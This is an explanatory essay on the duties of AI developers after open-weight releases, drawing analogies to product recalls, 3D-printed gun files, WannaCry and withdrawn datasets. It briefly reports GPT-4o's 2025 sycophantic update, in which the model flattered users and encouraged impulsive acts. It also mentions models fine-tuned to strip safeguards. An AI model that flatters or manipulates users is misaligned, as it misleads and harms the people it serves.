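# What developers owe after releasing AI model weights that cannot be recalled

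## What does a developer lose when weights go public?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The developer, the organisation that trained the model and released its weights, cannot take the copies back. But it can keep learning about the model for months or years, and may discover problems that affect users or the public. There is no settled view of what it must do then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says it is unclear even who should be responsible for the results when somebody modifies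 an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

### How one file becomes many

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on machines it controls, and users send requests and receive only the answers. With an open release, users download the weights and run the model on their own computers or on rented ones. Bengio and colleagues describe several benefits: researchers can study the model, small organisations can adapt it to neglected languages or specialised work, and users can keep sensitive data on their own computers. They also point out that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers publish the weights but not the training code and data.

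Copying a model takes very few resources compared with making one. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The finished model is a 60.8 GiB file of about 117 billion numbers, which fits on a memory stick and runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory.

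A release usually begins with an upload to a model hub, a website that stores and distributes model files. The largest hub, Hugging Face, reported (2026) that it grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. But developers can release a model without a hub. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in 2024 that the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a protocol that lets users pass files to each other without any single party in control.

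People who download the weights then modify them, and the result is called a derivative. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as text in a language the original handles badly. Quantization stores each number less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Merging combines several models into one, and an adapter is a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour. Making a derivative typically takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch.

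*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's base model, and the other 128 all descended from two of those eighteen, both fine-tunes. About a third of the models on the hub had no model card (the page that describes a model's uses and limits), and cards tended to get shorter from parent to child. A warning that IBM added to its own card could therefore easily be missing from the derivatives' cards.

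People can get gpt-oss-120b from several sources besides OpenAI. LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, has its own listing for the model, which shows 2 million downloads. One user converted LM Studio's compressed version to another format and uploaded it to Hugging Face, where people downloaded it 479 times in a month. The listing there gives OpenAI's original as the base model. NVIDIA distributes a packaged copy under its own licence agreement, with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to various companies that host the weights, so those customers download nothing and get whichever version the host has installed.

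Nobody seems to have a firm count of a released model's derivatives. Fortune (2026), citing a company statement, reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its own hub, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day, in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. Copies kept elsewhere may explain some of this twofold gap. A derivative's distance from the original matters too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

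### One update that OpenAI reversed, and one release that it could not

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, the hosted model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's tests before launch had missed the problem, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI described its response in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff monitored early use and feedback for two days after the rollout finished. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which immediately reduced much of the effect. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, and about 24 hours later every user had it.

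Three months later OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the two events in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update, but it could not have undone the release of gpt-oss-120b if that model had had a fault that called for a reversal. They do not suggest that it had one. By the time they wrote, gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. OpenAI knew when it released the model that it could not reverse the release. Its model card warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the weights to get past refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

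### Revoking, seeing, fixing

In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI relied on three separate powers. It could see how people used the model, push a change to every user, and withdraw the bad version. An open release weakens or removes each of these powers in a different way.

The most obvious loss is the power to revoke access. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), it disabled both models for everyone worldwide. In its statement on the directive (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people used. Whether or not the order was justified, Anthropic could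 comply because it hosted the models. A developer cannot cut off access to published weights, which is why product recall law fits them badly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back.

Hubs can still delete their copies of released weights. Bengio and colleagues think that this puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious users, while motivated ones can still find the file elsewhere. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where takedown requests have a better chance of working. A developer can therefore restrict some models more effectively than others after release, but only if other companies cooperate.

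Developers also lose the ability to see how their models are used, and many users want it that way. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does so to keep patients' records away from the developer. The provider of a hosted model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Anthropic even required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, and conceded that the policy had real drawbacks with customers. After an open release, Tse and colleagues write, developers can neither observe deployments nor trace a particular misuse to its source. They can't see private use, but they still have public signals such as download counts, complaints and openly posted derivatives, and researchers are working on methods for tracing copies.

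The developer also loses the power to push a fix. OpenAI's change to the system prompt reached every ChatGPT user overnight, and none of them had to do anything. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a correction just as fast, but each user has to hear of it, want it and install it. Bengio and colleagues write that hosts of closed models can roll out fixes universally, while open-weight developers cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt theirs. A firm that fine-tuned the old weights faces more work, because it may have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new ones. Filters that sit outside the model are even weaker against a hostile user, who can leave them out.

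### What the developer keeps

A developer that publishes only weights still holds its training data, training methods and test results. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned internal versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology, chemistry and cyberattack, to test whether they reached the "High" capability level in its safety policy. It concluded that they did not, and it never released them. Open weights help outsiders run similar experiments, but outsiders start without OpenAI's data or training tools. So the developer is probably best placed to say how far a reported fault extends.

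The developer also keeps a recognised name and control over pages where people find the model. In September 2026 OpenAI's documentation page for gpt-oss-120b still presented it as the company's most powerful open-weight model and linked to the download. The same page could carry a warning or send readers to a replacement. The developer also controls the model's download page on a hub. The history of the gpt-oss-120b page on Hugging Face includes an updated licence file and fixes that a Hugging Face employee submitted for the chat template, which arranges a conversation in the format the model expects. Such edits help people who download the model afterwards but don't change copies that people already have.

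Finally, the developer can publish corrected weights, a better model, or a guard model that screens requests and answers. Tse and colleagues accept that anyone with the weights can bypass a guard model, but they recommend one because it prevents accidents, deters unsophisticated abusers and gives other firms something to build on.

### Five things a developer might owe

These remaining abilities are the basis for a list of possible duties. Casper and colleagues mention several of these duties among the non-technical measures that earlier writers proposed for open-weight models, including reporting incidents, attending to misuse and user feedback, and replacing hazardous models.

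- Warn users, hubs and sometimes the public of a danger that comes to light after release.
- Monitor what is visible, such as derivatives, bug reports and signs of misuse.
- Publish mitigations, whether new weights, a filter or instructions for safer use.
- Discourage old versions. A developer can deprecate a version (mark it as no longer recommended while leaving it available), take down its own copy, or steer people to a successor release, a newer model that it offers as the replacement.
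- Report incidents to a regulator or another responsible body when the model has played a part in serious harm.

None of these requires the developer to get a copy back. They depend on one another, and most of all on monitoring, since a developer that never monitors will have little to warn about or report. A rule that punished only those who knew of a danger would give developers a reason not to monitor.

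People who say that a developer "owes" one of these things may mean a legal duty, a voluntary commitment or a moral claim. A legal duty comes from a statute, a regulation or a court ruling, and somebody can enforce it with a fine or damages. A voluntary commitment is a promise, and a company that breaks it mostly risks its reputation. A moral claim is an argument that the developer ought to act even if no law or promise requires it, perhaps because it created the risk, or because it knows more than anyone else and can easily give a warning.

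The categories are easy to confuse in practice. The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act, the European Union's statute on artificial intelligence, covers the tracking and reporting of serious incidents. Bengio and colleagues describe the code as non-binding and its signatories as having made a commitment, while Tse and colleagues cite it as regulation that requires such reporting. The difference matters to a developer that never signed, which would have to look at the Act itself. Tse and colleagues come from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. In their framework, they recommend that developers monitor the effects of even their lowest-risk open releases through whatever feedback channels exist. It is notable that an open-weight developer helped write this recommendation, but Z.AI's involvement does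 not amount to a promise to follow it.

### Two cases

Two invented cases help distinguish the duties. In each, a developer learns of a problem months after releasing an open model. In the flaw case, a coding model often writes insecure code for honest users. In the misuse case, a model gives criminals serious help once someone has removed its safeguards, the measures in or around a model that are meant to prevent harmful use or output.

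In the flaw case, users also want the holes in their software fixed, and many would install a corrected version if they heard of one and the change were easy. Not knowing who has the old weights is therefore a bigger problem for the developer than being unable to revoke them. The hardest people to reach are those several steps away, such as a company whose product contains a compressed copy of somebody else's fine-tune and whose engineers may not know which original model it came from. The developer can also tell users which versions have the problem, what sort of code it affects, and what to check in programs the model has already written.

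In the misuse case, the copies that most need the fix belong to the people least willing to install it. These people may not have had to remove the safeguards themselves, because one skilled team can post a version without them for anyone to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The developer's inability to revoke copies matters most here, and releasing a better-protected successor does nothing about the copies criminals already have. It is also less obvious whom to warn. Ordinary users face little danger from their own copies, whereas likely victims, hubs, security teams and the police could act on the information. If the developer publishes a detailed notice, more criminals might learn which model to download.

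A developer who receives a report of dangerous output may not know at first whether someone removed the model's safeguards on purpose. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards unintentionally, so the output may come from a criminal's modified copy or from a firm that only wanted a better customer-service assistant.

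## Why does a product recall not work for weights?

A company that finds a dangerous fault in a product it sells usually has to stop supplying it (a withdrawal) and get back, disable or repair the units that people already have (a recall). In everyday speech, people call both a "recall", but EU law distinguishes them. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the General Product Safety Regulation, has applied since December 13, 2024. According to a summary by the European Parliament, a company that has sold a dangerous product must correct the problem, by withdrawal or recall where appropriate, and immediately inform consumers and the authorities.

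An AI developer can withdraw its own download in minutes. Recalling the copies people have already downloaded is harder, although some steps of an ordinary recall carry over to weights better than others.

### What an ordinary recall relies on

A recall starts when somebody notices the fault and tells the regulator. For most household goods in the United States, section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately if they have good reason to think that a defect could create a substantial risk of injury to the public. Carmakers have five working days to report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, the CPSC also learns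 of hazards from hospital injury reports and consumer complaints.

The company then stops supply. At CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop* (2017), staff described asking retailers to block sales of the product at the till and online, and to set the remaining stock aside. CPSC negotiates nearly all recalls with the company and very rarely orders one.

Next the company has to locate the affected units. This is easy for cars because each one has its own identification number, which state registration offices keep with the owner's name and address. Carmakers usually get their mailing lists from these offices, according to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), though the addresses become less reliable as cars change hands.

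Makers of other products have less information for tracing their buyers. Children's products sold in the United States must carry a tracking label with the maker, the place and date of production, and the batch. A parent can use the label to check whether a recall covers their cot, but the manufacturer doesn't know who bought it. Medical devices carry a unique device identifier, which combines a code for the model with details such as the lot or serial number. The identifier doesn't include the patient, so hospitals have to record who received which device. For some implants, though, the US Food and Drug Administration orders manufacturers to track each device to its patient.

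Then the company contacts the owners. Carmakers must write to them by first-class mail within 60 days of filing the defect report, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). The EU regulation, reprinted in EdLaw's *Recalls, remedies and penalties*, provides for direct notice to affected consumers, a standard form for the notice and a choice of remedies.

A car recall normally gives the owner a free repair. A recall of household goods may offer a repair, replacement or refund, and the company may not need the product back. For example, in a recall of about 128 pressure washers, the seller, Longer 3D, asked owners to cut the power cord in half and send a photograph in return for a full refund (CPSC, 2026).

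Finally, companies report a recall's progress to regulators. Carmakers report their repairs to NHTSA every quarter for eight quarters and then once a year for three years. The agency divides the number of vehicles repaired by the number recalled to get a completion rate, leaving out vehicles that have been exported, stolen or scrapped. Vehicles that are inspected and need no repair count as repaired. CPSC requires monthly progress reports, but GAO found that only 61% of firms had submitted theirs more than three-quarters of the time.

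### Ordinary recalls miss many units

According to NHTSA, major manufacturers had repaired 61% of the vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022 by the fifth quarterly report. The annual rate ranged from 52% for 2015 recalls to 69% for 2022 recalls. Completion seems to depend heavily on how soon the carmaker offers a repair. The rate was roughly 80% when the offer came within 60 days of the carmaker reporting the defect, and roughly 50% when owners had to wait a year.

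Carmakers can get more recalled cars repaired if they keep trying. Faulty Takata air bags have killed 27 people in the United States. Manufacturers contacted owners at least monthly, offered loan cars and sent out mobile repair teams. GAO reported that these and other measures brought the completion rate to almost 80%. Even so, Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026), citing data from the company Recall Masters, puts the long-term ceiling for vehicle recall completion at 75% to 87%.

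The figures for consumer goods are much worse. CPSC staff analysed 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2013 to 2016 and found that companies had corrected about 65% of units across the whole supply chain, but only about 6% of those that consumers already had. Most of that gap comes from stock that manufacturers, distributors and shops still held. This is a discouraging precedent for open-weight models, because their developers have no unsold stock to raise the overall rate.

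Other estimates for consumer goods are also low. Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) estimates that people return or discard only 6% to 10% of recalled products. WSB-TV, citing research by the nonprofit Kids in Danger, reported that 22% of children's products recalled in 2022 were returned, repaired or destroyed. That figure is based on patchy records. Kids in Danger's *Recall Reality Report* (2024) acknowledges that the group made 96 requests to CPSC and got only 34 reports with enough data.

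These rates probably understate how much danger the recalls removed, because many people throw a cheap product away without telling anyone, and others keep it but use it more carefully. CPSC's *Report to Congress Pursuant to Section 104(e)* says, for similar reasons, that correction rates likely underestimate the success of recall notices. At the 2017 workshop, the lawyer Charles Samuels complained that the agency compared corrections with all units ever distributed instead of only those still in use.

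Recalls work much better when the company knows who its customers are. In the 2017 data, consumers responded in about 50% of cases when the company could contact all or nearly all of them directly, compared with 6% when it relied on a press release. Direct contact probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since companies with customer lists may sell different kinds of products. But Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, called direct-notice recalls the most effective and listed improving direct notice as CPSC's first priority.

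A notice that led half of a model's users to install a fix would do better than most recalls of household goods. A developer therefore can't excuse itself from acting just because its efforts would miss many users.

GAO reported, without giving a figure, that vehicle recalls have very high completion rates when the manufacturer can send the fix over the air as a software update. These repairs require almost nothing of the owner, but they depend on a connection between the manufacturer and the car. OpenAI had an equivalent connection when it reversed the GPT-4o update, but downloaded weights have none. Even if a developer built an updater into its own program for running the model, users could open the same file in another program or keep their machines offline.

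### Which steps carry over to weights

| Step | What an ordinary recall relies on | After an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Complaints, injury reports and duties to report | Half works: public reports arrive, but private use stays hidden |
| Stop supply | Control over production, and shops that cooperate | Works for the developer's own downloads; other suppliers may continue |
| Trace units | Serial numbers, batch labels and owner registers | Mostly fails |
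| Notify owners | Postal addresses, customer lists and publicity | Half works: the developer can reach registered downloaders and the general public |
| Offer a remedy | Repair, replacement or refund | Half works: the developer can publish a fix, but users must install it |
| Check completion | Repaired units as a share of recalled units | Fails: nobody knows either number |

Developers can detect some faults without watching every use of a model, just as carmakers rely on garages, owners and crash reports. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that the regulation of AI medical devices should depend less on approval before sale and more on surveillance afterwards. Sharkey also expects lawsuits to reveal information about risks that regulators do not yet understand. That could help with open-weight models, because an injured person may know about a harm that the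 developer never saw. However, the person may not know which model the harmful product used.

Model weights are much harder to trace than physical products. Two unmodified copies of gpt-oss-120b are identical, so a person who finds one can't tell from the file who downloaded it or who else has it. A digital fingerprint of the file can show that a copy matches the original, but the fingerprint changes when somebody fine-tunes or compresses the model.

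Notices work better, at least for people who got the file directly from the developer. Hugging Face lets a developer require users to log in and share their username and email address before they download a model. The resulting list is a bit like the warranty registrations that appliance makers use to find their customers, and the CPSC figures suggest it could be far more effective than a public announcement. But it leaves out everybody who got the model from a friend, another hub or a derivative. For IBM's Granite 3.1, whose family tree ran to five generations, a list of people who downloaded the base model would have missed many of those affected. Requiring registration can also discourage the users who most value privacy, and a criminal can register with a throwaway address.

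A refund is not a useful remedy when the download was free. The other remedies, repair and replacement, both require some work from the user. GAO found that convenience strongly influences whether car owners respond to a recall, and the same is probably true of engineers who would have to test a new model before relying on it.

The last step fails almost completely for weights. Longer 3D could treat a photograph of a severed cord as decent evidence that a pressure washer would not hurt anyone, but a screenshot of an empty folder is weak evidence that a model is gone, because the user may have another copy. The developer also can't calculate anything like NHTSA's completion rate. It can count downloads of the corrected version, but one person may download a model many times or install a single download on a thousand machines.

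An order to recall a model would face the same obstacles. Under the EU AI Act, regulators can order the recall of a general-purpose model, and American courts have sometimes considered whether manufacturers have a duty to recall. A developer that received such an order could take down its files, send notices and publish a replacement, but it could not show that the old copies were gone.

### Why the last 1% matters more

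Suppose that 100,000 cars have a fault that causes ten serious crashes a year. If the manufacturer repairs 70% of them, it removes about 70% of the hazard, leaving roughly three crashes a year, and the 30,000 unrepaired cars can't produce more unrepaired cars. The reduction is only approximately proportional because some cars are more dangerous than others. Taxis, for example, spend far more time on the road than most cars, and Claims Journal's *1 in 4 Taxis, Rideshare Vehicles Have Unfixed Recalls* (2026) reported that more than a quarter of taxis and rideshare vehicles in 16 US cities had at least one open recall.

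Suppose that 10,000 people have a copy of a dangerous model, and the developer gets 99% of them to delete it. A hundred copies remain. If each holder passes the file to one new person a week, the number of copies doubles every week. After six weeks there are 6,400, and after seven there are 12,800, more than before the deletion. If a fraction *f* of the copies is deleted, the rest must double log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) times to return to the original number. That is about 6.6 doublings if 99% are deleted, and about ten if 99.9% are.

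The weekly doubling is invented, and real sharing would slow down once most people who wanted the file had it. But the 60.8 GiB file for gpt-oss-120b takes only about nine minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If one copy remained on a public server, everyone who knew where to look could download it.

This argument applies mainly to misuse, where people actively want the old version. In the flaw case, the hazard comes from the copies that honest users are running. A programmer who replaces the faulty coding model has no reason to look for it again. If 70% of its use moves to a corrected version, and that use is typical, about 70% of the new insecure code stops appearing, much as with the cars. The insecure code the model has already written is still there, and newcomers may download the old version by mistake, but a partial recall of a flawed model could still do a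 lot of good.

### What a takedown can still do

When a developer or hub deletes a model's page (often called delisting), it removes one source of the model but not the copies people have already downloaded. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 and took the weights down within about a day because they had missed a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the model posted it again. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, also remained available from other sources after its original page disappeared.

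A takedown can still make the file harder to find. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 public copies, a casual searcher might have a 1% chance of finding any particular copy, and a determined searcher who knows the forums and file-sharing networks might have a 30% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of finding at least one of *k* copies is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, where *q* is the chance for a single copy. With all 1,000 online, both people are practically certain to succeed. If hubs delete 990 of them, the casual searcher's chance drops to about 10%, but the determined searcher's is still about 97%.

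The numbers are made up, and the independence assumption is generous, since one popular link can make a copy easy for everybody to find. But the numbers fit the distinction Bengio and colleagues draw between casual and motivated malicious users. How much a takedown helps depends on who is likely to cause the harm. If most of it comes from people acting on impulse with a model that is easy to download, delisting could prevent a good deal of it. Delisting offers far less protection against an organised group that needs only one copy.

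A takedown is also much more likely to work in the first hour, before many people have finished downloading, than in the sixth month, when thousands of derivatives may exist. Even a late takedown can give likely victims time to prepare. In the growth example, deleting 99% of the copies delayed the spread by more than six weeks, which might be long enough for a software company to fix a security hole that the model helps criminals exploit.

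Delisting also does harm, much of it to honest users. Some programs download a model from a hub by name when they are first installed, so deleting the model can break them without warning. Researchers lose an easy way to study the fault. A developer that deletes the whole page also loses one of the most obvious places to post a warning. When a model is delisted because of a flaw, the developer would usually do better to remove the files but keep the page, with an explanation of the problem and a link to the corrected version.

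## How have other fields dealt with dangerous files that could not be withdrawn?

Like released model weights, designs for printable guns, stolen attack software, videos of students and unlisted phone numbers have all spread beyond the control of whoever first published or lost them. The people who tried to limit the harm had very different powers, and only some had a legal duty to act.

### Gun files and a takedown that came too late

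Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns and gun parts. In May 2013 the US State Department told it to take down several files, including those for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator, while officials decided whether posting them online broke arms export rules. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the pistol's files about 100,000 times in two days, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites.

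The company sued, and the US government settled in 2018. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an April 2026 post on a University of Richmond law journal's website, the settlement came before the courts had definitively decided whether the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects such files.

New Jersey's attorney general then threatened legal action in July 2018 unless Defense Distributed stopped publishing the files for use by New Jersey residents, as Judge Krause (2026) recounts in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The company took the files offline and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead. In November the state made it a crime to give such files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company resumed online distribution in 2020, but it now screens recipients and turns away everyone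 outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

Defense Distributed also challenged the New Jersey measures in court and has so far lost. In February 2026, Judge Krause held for a unanimous federal appeals court that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. The company had given too few facts for the court to tell which kind its files were. The judges listed five things to consider: the technical nature of the code, how it is used, who exchanges it, for what purpose, and with what message. They did not decide whether New Jersey's law would survive if the files counted as speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection for their code.

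Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the U.S. Supreme Court to reject the five-part test and follow another appeals court's approach. In 2000, that court treated code that communicates ideas as speech covered by the First Amendment, even though the code also performs a function. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). By early December the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

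It is hard to say what these thirteen years of effort achieved. According to the petition, millions of downloads followed the company's publications. Neither the federal demand nor the New Jersey law required the company to trace those copies or contact the people who had them. The restrictions probably deterred some casual searchers in New Jersey, much as delisting a model would.

The gun files resemble the misuse case, in which the people who want the old file are the ones causing the danger. Defense Distributed argues that its files do not run by themselves and merely store information, and an AI developer could say much the same about weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is legally unclear whether weights are speech.

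But New Jersey could let licensed gun manufacturers have the files because a licensing system already existed, and nobody needs a licence to run a language model. A gun file is also useful for making only one kind of object, while a model that helps criminals may also help far more honest users write software and translate letters. Cutting off the model would therefore harm honest users much more than cutting off the gun files would.

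### Stolen attack tools and a patch for the targets

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools taken from the US National Security Agency. On May 12 criminals used some of this material to spread WannaCry, a program that got in through a flaw in Windows, locked people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. BetaNews' *Microsoft patches Windows XP to fight the WannaCrypt ransomware attacks* reported more than 45,000 attacks in nearly 100 countries at that early stage, and Engadget's *Microsoft patches Windows XP to fight 'WannaCrypt' attacks (updated)* (2017) listed England's National Health Service among the victims.

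Nobody could retrieve the tools, so Microsoft protected the computers they could be used to attack. It had fixed the flaw in March, a month before the leak, with an update for every version of Windows it still supported. The NSA had reportedly warned the company after learning of the theft. But the March update did not reach ordinary users of Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014.

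Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) describes how the company responded to the attack. It took the "highly unusual" step of offering the fix to everyone running Windows XP, Windows 8 or Windows Server 2003, versions that by then got updates only under custom support arrangements. On the same day it updated its antivirus program to detect WannaCry, and ten days later it released a tool to remove the malware from infected machines. Microsoft described the extra patches as its own decision to protect its customers and cited no legal duty. The Shadow Brokers were anonymous, so nobody could be held to a duty to warn.

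Unlike a takedown, patching a computer protected it from this attack regardless of how many copies of the tools were in circulation. But two months after the update's release, many owners had not installed it and were still vulnerable.

In the misuse case, a developer could do some of what the NSA reportedly did. If its model is good at exploiting a flaw in a particular program, the developer could tell the program's maker privately and wait for a fix before saying anything in public. The rest of the analogy is weaker, because Microsoft made the software under attack and could send updates directly to most of the machines running it, whereas an AI developer usually has no control over what its model is used against. The attack also depended on one flaw, while a capable model may help criminals find the next one or write convincing fraudulent emails, which software updates can't stop people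 from believing.

The patch for Windows XP is closer to the case of a model with a flaw. The hospitals and firms still running XP were honest users, and some presumably had equipment that would not work with anything newer. An AI developer may likewise find that honest users have built products on an old model. If it fixes only the newest version, those users have to choose between living with the flaw and making a difficult switch. Microsoft's decision is a precedent for fixing the old version too, though a company that fixed every old version might give users less reason to upgrade.

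### Withdrawn datasets that researchers kept using

DukeMTMC is a set of surveillance videos that researchers made at Duke University in 2014 to study how to track people across cameras. The investigation *Duke Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking Dataset* describes more than 14 hours of footage from eight cameras of 2,000 students walking to and from class. According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers make and use such data, the people in the footage had not consented to this use, and the dataset went to researchers in the US, Europe and China. MS-Celeb-1M is a very large collection of face photographs that Microsoft gathered from the web. The creators withdrew both datasets in 2019, after the researchers Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace and the *Financial Times* drew attention to them.

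Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined what happened next in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). They chose three datasets from a list of 54 used for face and person recognition. DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were the most cited of those that their creators had withdrawn, while Labeled Faces in the Wild was still available. For each dataset, they listed the derivatives they could find, including models trained on it, and collected the papers that cited the original or a derivative. They found 1,393 such papers for DukeMTMC and 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M. Peng read about a fifth of each group and a smaller share for Labeled Faces in the Wild, 946 different papers in all, and recorded whether each one had used the data or only mentioned it.

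The sample included 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives and 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives in papers published in 2020, the year after the datasets were withdrawn. If the sample was typical, the full totals for that year were roughly 370 and 275. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because they kept finding papers that used derivatives missing from their list. But some of the experiments published in 2020 must have been done before the withdrawal. The figures are better evidence that use continued than of how much the withdrawal reduced it.

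Most of the continued use was through derivatives. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC, so in a narrow sense its takedown succeeded, but two derived datasets containing the original images were still available. MS-Celeb-1M was available in full from two archives, and five datasets derived from it and 20 online repositories with models trained on it also remained.

The creators had also done very little to tell people to stop using the data. The MS-Celeb-1M site contained only filler text, and Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed the data because the research challenge was over. Taking down the site also removed the licence, which prohibited people from redistributing the data. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised publicly and admitted breaking research ethics rules, but the explanation did not appear in official channels. Somebody who found a copy in 2020 might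 well not have known that anything was wrong, although the creators could have warned them with little effort.

A clear notice might not have changed much, though. Peng and colleagues cite several studies showing that scientists went on citing papers after journals had formally retracted them. They also report that the creators of Labeled Faces in the Wild added a disclaimer in 2019, twelve years after release, warning against using it to conclude that an algorithm was suitable for commercial purposes. Companies still advertised four commercial systems using their scores on it. Licences also had little effect, as only three of 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M kept its restriction to non-commercial research.

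Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined over time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using it on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2022, compared with the earlier 21. However, its counts came from web searches for the dataset's name, so it may have missed projects that Peng and colleagues would have found.

Withdrawn datasets are probably the closest of the four analogies to open weights. Both have a public source, honest users, and derivatives that outlive the original. But the differences mostly make the prospects for weights worse than the comparison suggests. Academics need journals and conferences to accept their work, and Peng and colleagues want them to help enforce withdrawals. A company running a modified model on its own servers needs no such acceptance. Researchers also publish what they used, which is the only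 reason anybody could do this count. However, the developer in the flaw case may be able to offer users something better than what they have, whereas no corrected version of a dataset could undo the filming of 2,000 students.

### Personal data and the duty to tell others

As far as the dataset creators' public accounts show, no legal rule forced them to contact the people who had copies. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does contain such a rule. Under the GDPR, people can in certain circumstances require a controller, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to erase data about them.

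The law firm Arthur Cox's *Withdrawal of Consent* explains that, under Article 17(2) of the GDPR, a controller that must erase data it has made public must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers using the data that the person wants links and copies erased. What counts as reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. Under Article 19, the controller must also tell each recipient to whom it has disclosed the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the controller must say who the recipients are.

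In Belgium, the telecoms company Proximus published phone directories using lists from other phone companies. A customer of one of those companies, Telenet, asked Proximus to leave out his details, and it did. Then Telenet sent a routine update that did not mark the details as confidential, and Proximus's system automatically put them back. After more requests, Proximus removed the entry again, asked Google to delete the links and notified the other directories it had given the details to. The Belgian regulator fined Proximus €20,000.

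The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, ruled on the case. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-129/21* (2022) requires a controller in Proximus's position to inform the directories that received the data from it. The controller must also inform the phone company that supplied the data, so that the next update does not restore the entry, and take reasonable steps to inform search engines. According to a summary on the legal site datenrecht.ch, anyone who receives such a notice must pass it on to the controllers to whom they sent the data.

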